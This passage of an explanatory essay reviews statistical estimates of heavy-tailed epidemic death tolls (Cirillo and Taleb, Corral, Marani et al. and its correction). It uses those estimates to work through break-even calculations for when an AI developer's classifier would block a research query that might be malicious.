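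In *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, Corral (2020) replied that a lognormal distribution, which has a finite average, fits the same data equally well. The estimated tail index kept rising as Corral restricted the fit to larger epidemics, as it would if the data were lognormal. A power law fit about as well as the lognormal only for the 21 largest epidemics.

This criticism undermines the claim about the tail index more than the warning about risk. Corral's fitted lognormal has an average of about 25 million deaths, and more than half of that comes from epidemics that would kill more people than exist. Capping the deaths in those epidemics at the world's population lowers the average to about 14 million, still nearly three times the average in the data.

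*Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) used a larger dataset of 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945. It estimated a tail index of 0.71 for intensity, meaning deaths per year as a share of the world's population. At that index, epidemics ten times as intense are about five times as rare, so they cause about twice as many deaths per year in the long run. Most of the expected harm comes from the most extreme events, which have the least data.

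Marani and colleagues' results also show how fragile such estimates are. They first calculated that an epidemic as intense as the 1918 flu would currently happen about once in 400 years, with a 95% interval of 332 to 489 years. After the 2023 *Correction for Marani et al.*, the article gives about 880 years, far outside the original interval, although the data and the tail index are the same. The estimated lifetime chance of experiencing an epidemic as intense as COVID-19 might have been without lockdowns and other measures fell from 38% to 17%.

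These figures describe natural epidemics, mostly from before modern medicine. A deliberate attack could fail completely or use a pathogen worse than any natural one. The data also can't show how often an AI model's answer would change the outcome.

These unknowns can change whether the developer should block a query. In the earlier case, one research query in 10,000 is malicious and blocking a legitimate one loses $2,500, so the developer should block if the expected harm from answering a malicious query exceeds about $25 million. Suppose the answer has a one-in-a-million chance of causing an epidemic, and count each death as $10 million. If the epidemic kills 76,000 people, the median in Cirillo and Taleb's data, the expected harm is $760,000 and the developer should answer. If it kills 4.9 million, the average, the expected harm is $49 million and the developer should block. The average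 is the right figure for an expected cost, but if the chance of an epidemic is one in ten million, the expected harm falls to $4.9 million and the developer should answer.

Measuring the lost value more precisely can't resolve this. If paired runs showed a loss of $2,000 or $3,000 instead of $2,500, the break-even harm would move only to $20 million or $30 million. A good safety record doesn't resolve it either. If a model had answered 1,000 malicious requests without a disaster, the chance of a disaster per request could still be as high as 0.3%. Ruling out a chance of one in a million would require about three million malicious requests answered without a disaster.

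Cirillo and Taleb argue that policy on risks like these should follow the precautionary principle and focus on the worst outcomes, not on averages or scenarios. For a classifier, that would favour a low threshold. But blocked research may also have a heavy tail of benefits, including vaccines that could stop an epidemic. In the example, the harm and the benefit would balance if one legitimate query in ten billion prevented an average epidemic. Nobody can measure a chance that small, but a developer can publish the break-even harm implied by its threshold, so that biosecurity experts can judge whether $25 million per malicious request is too high or too low.
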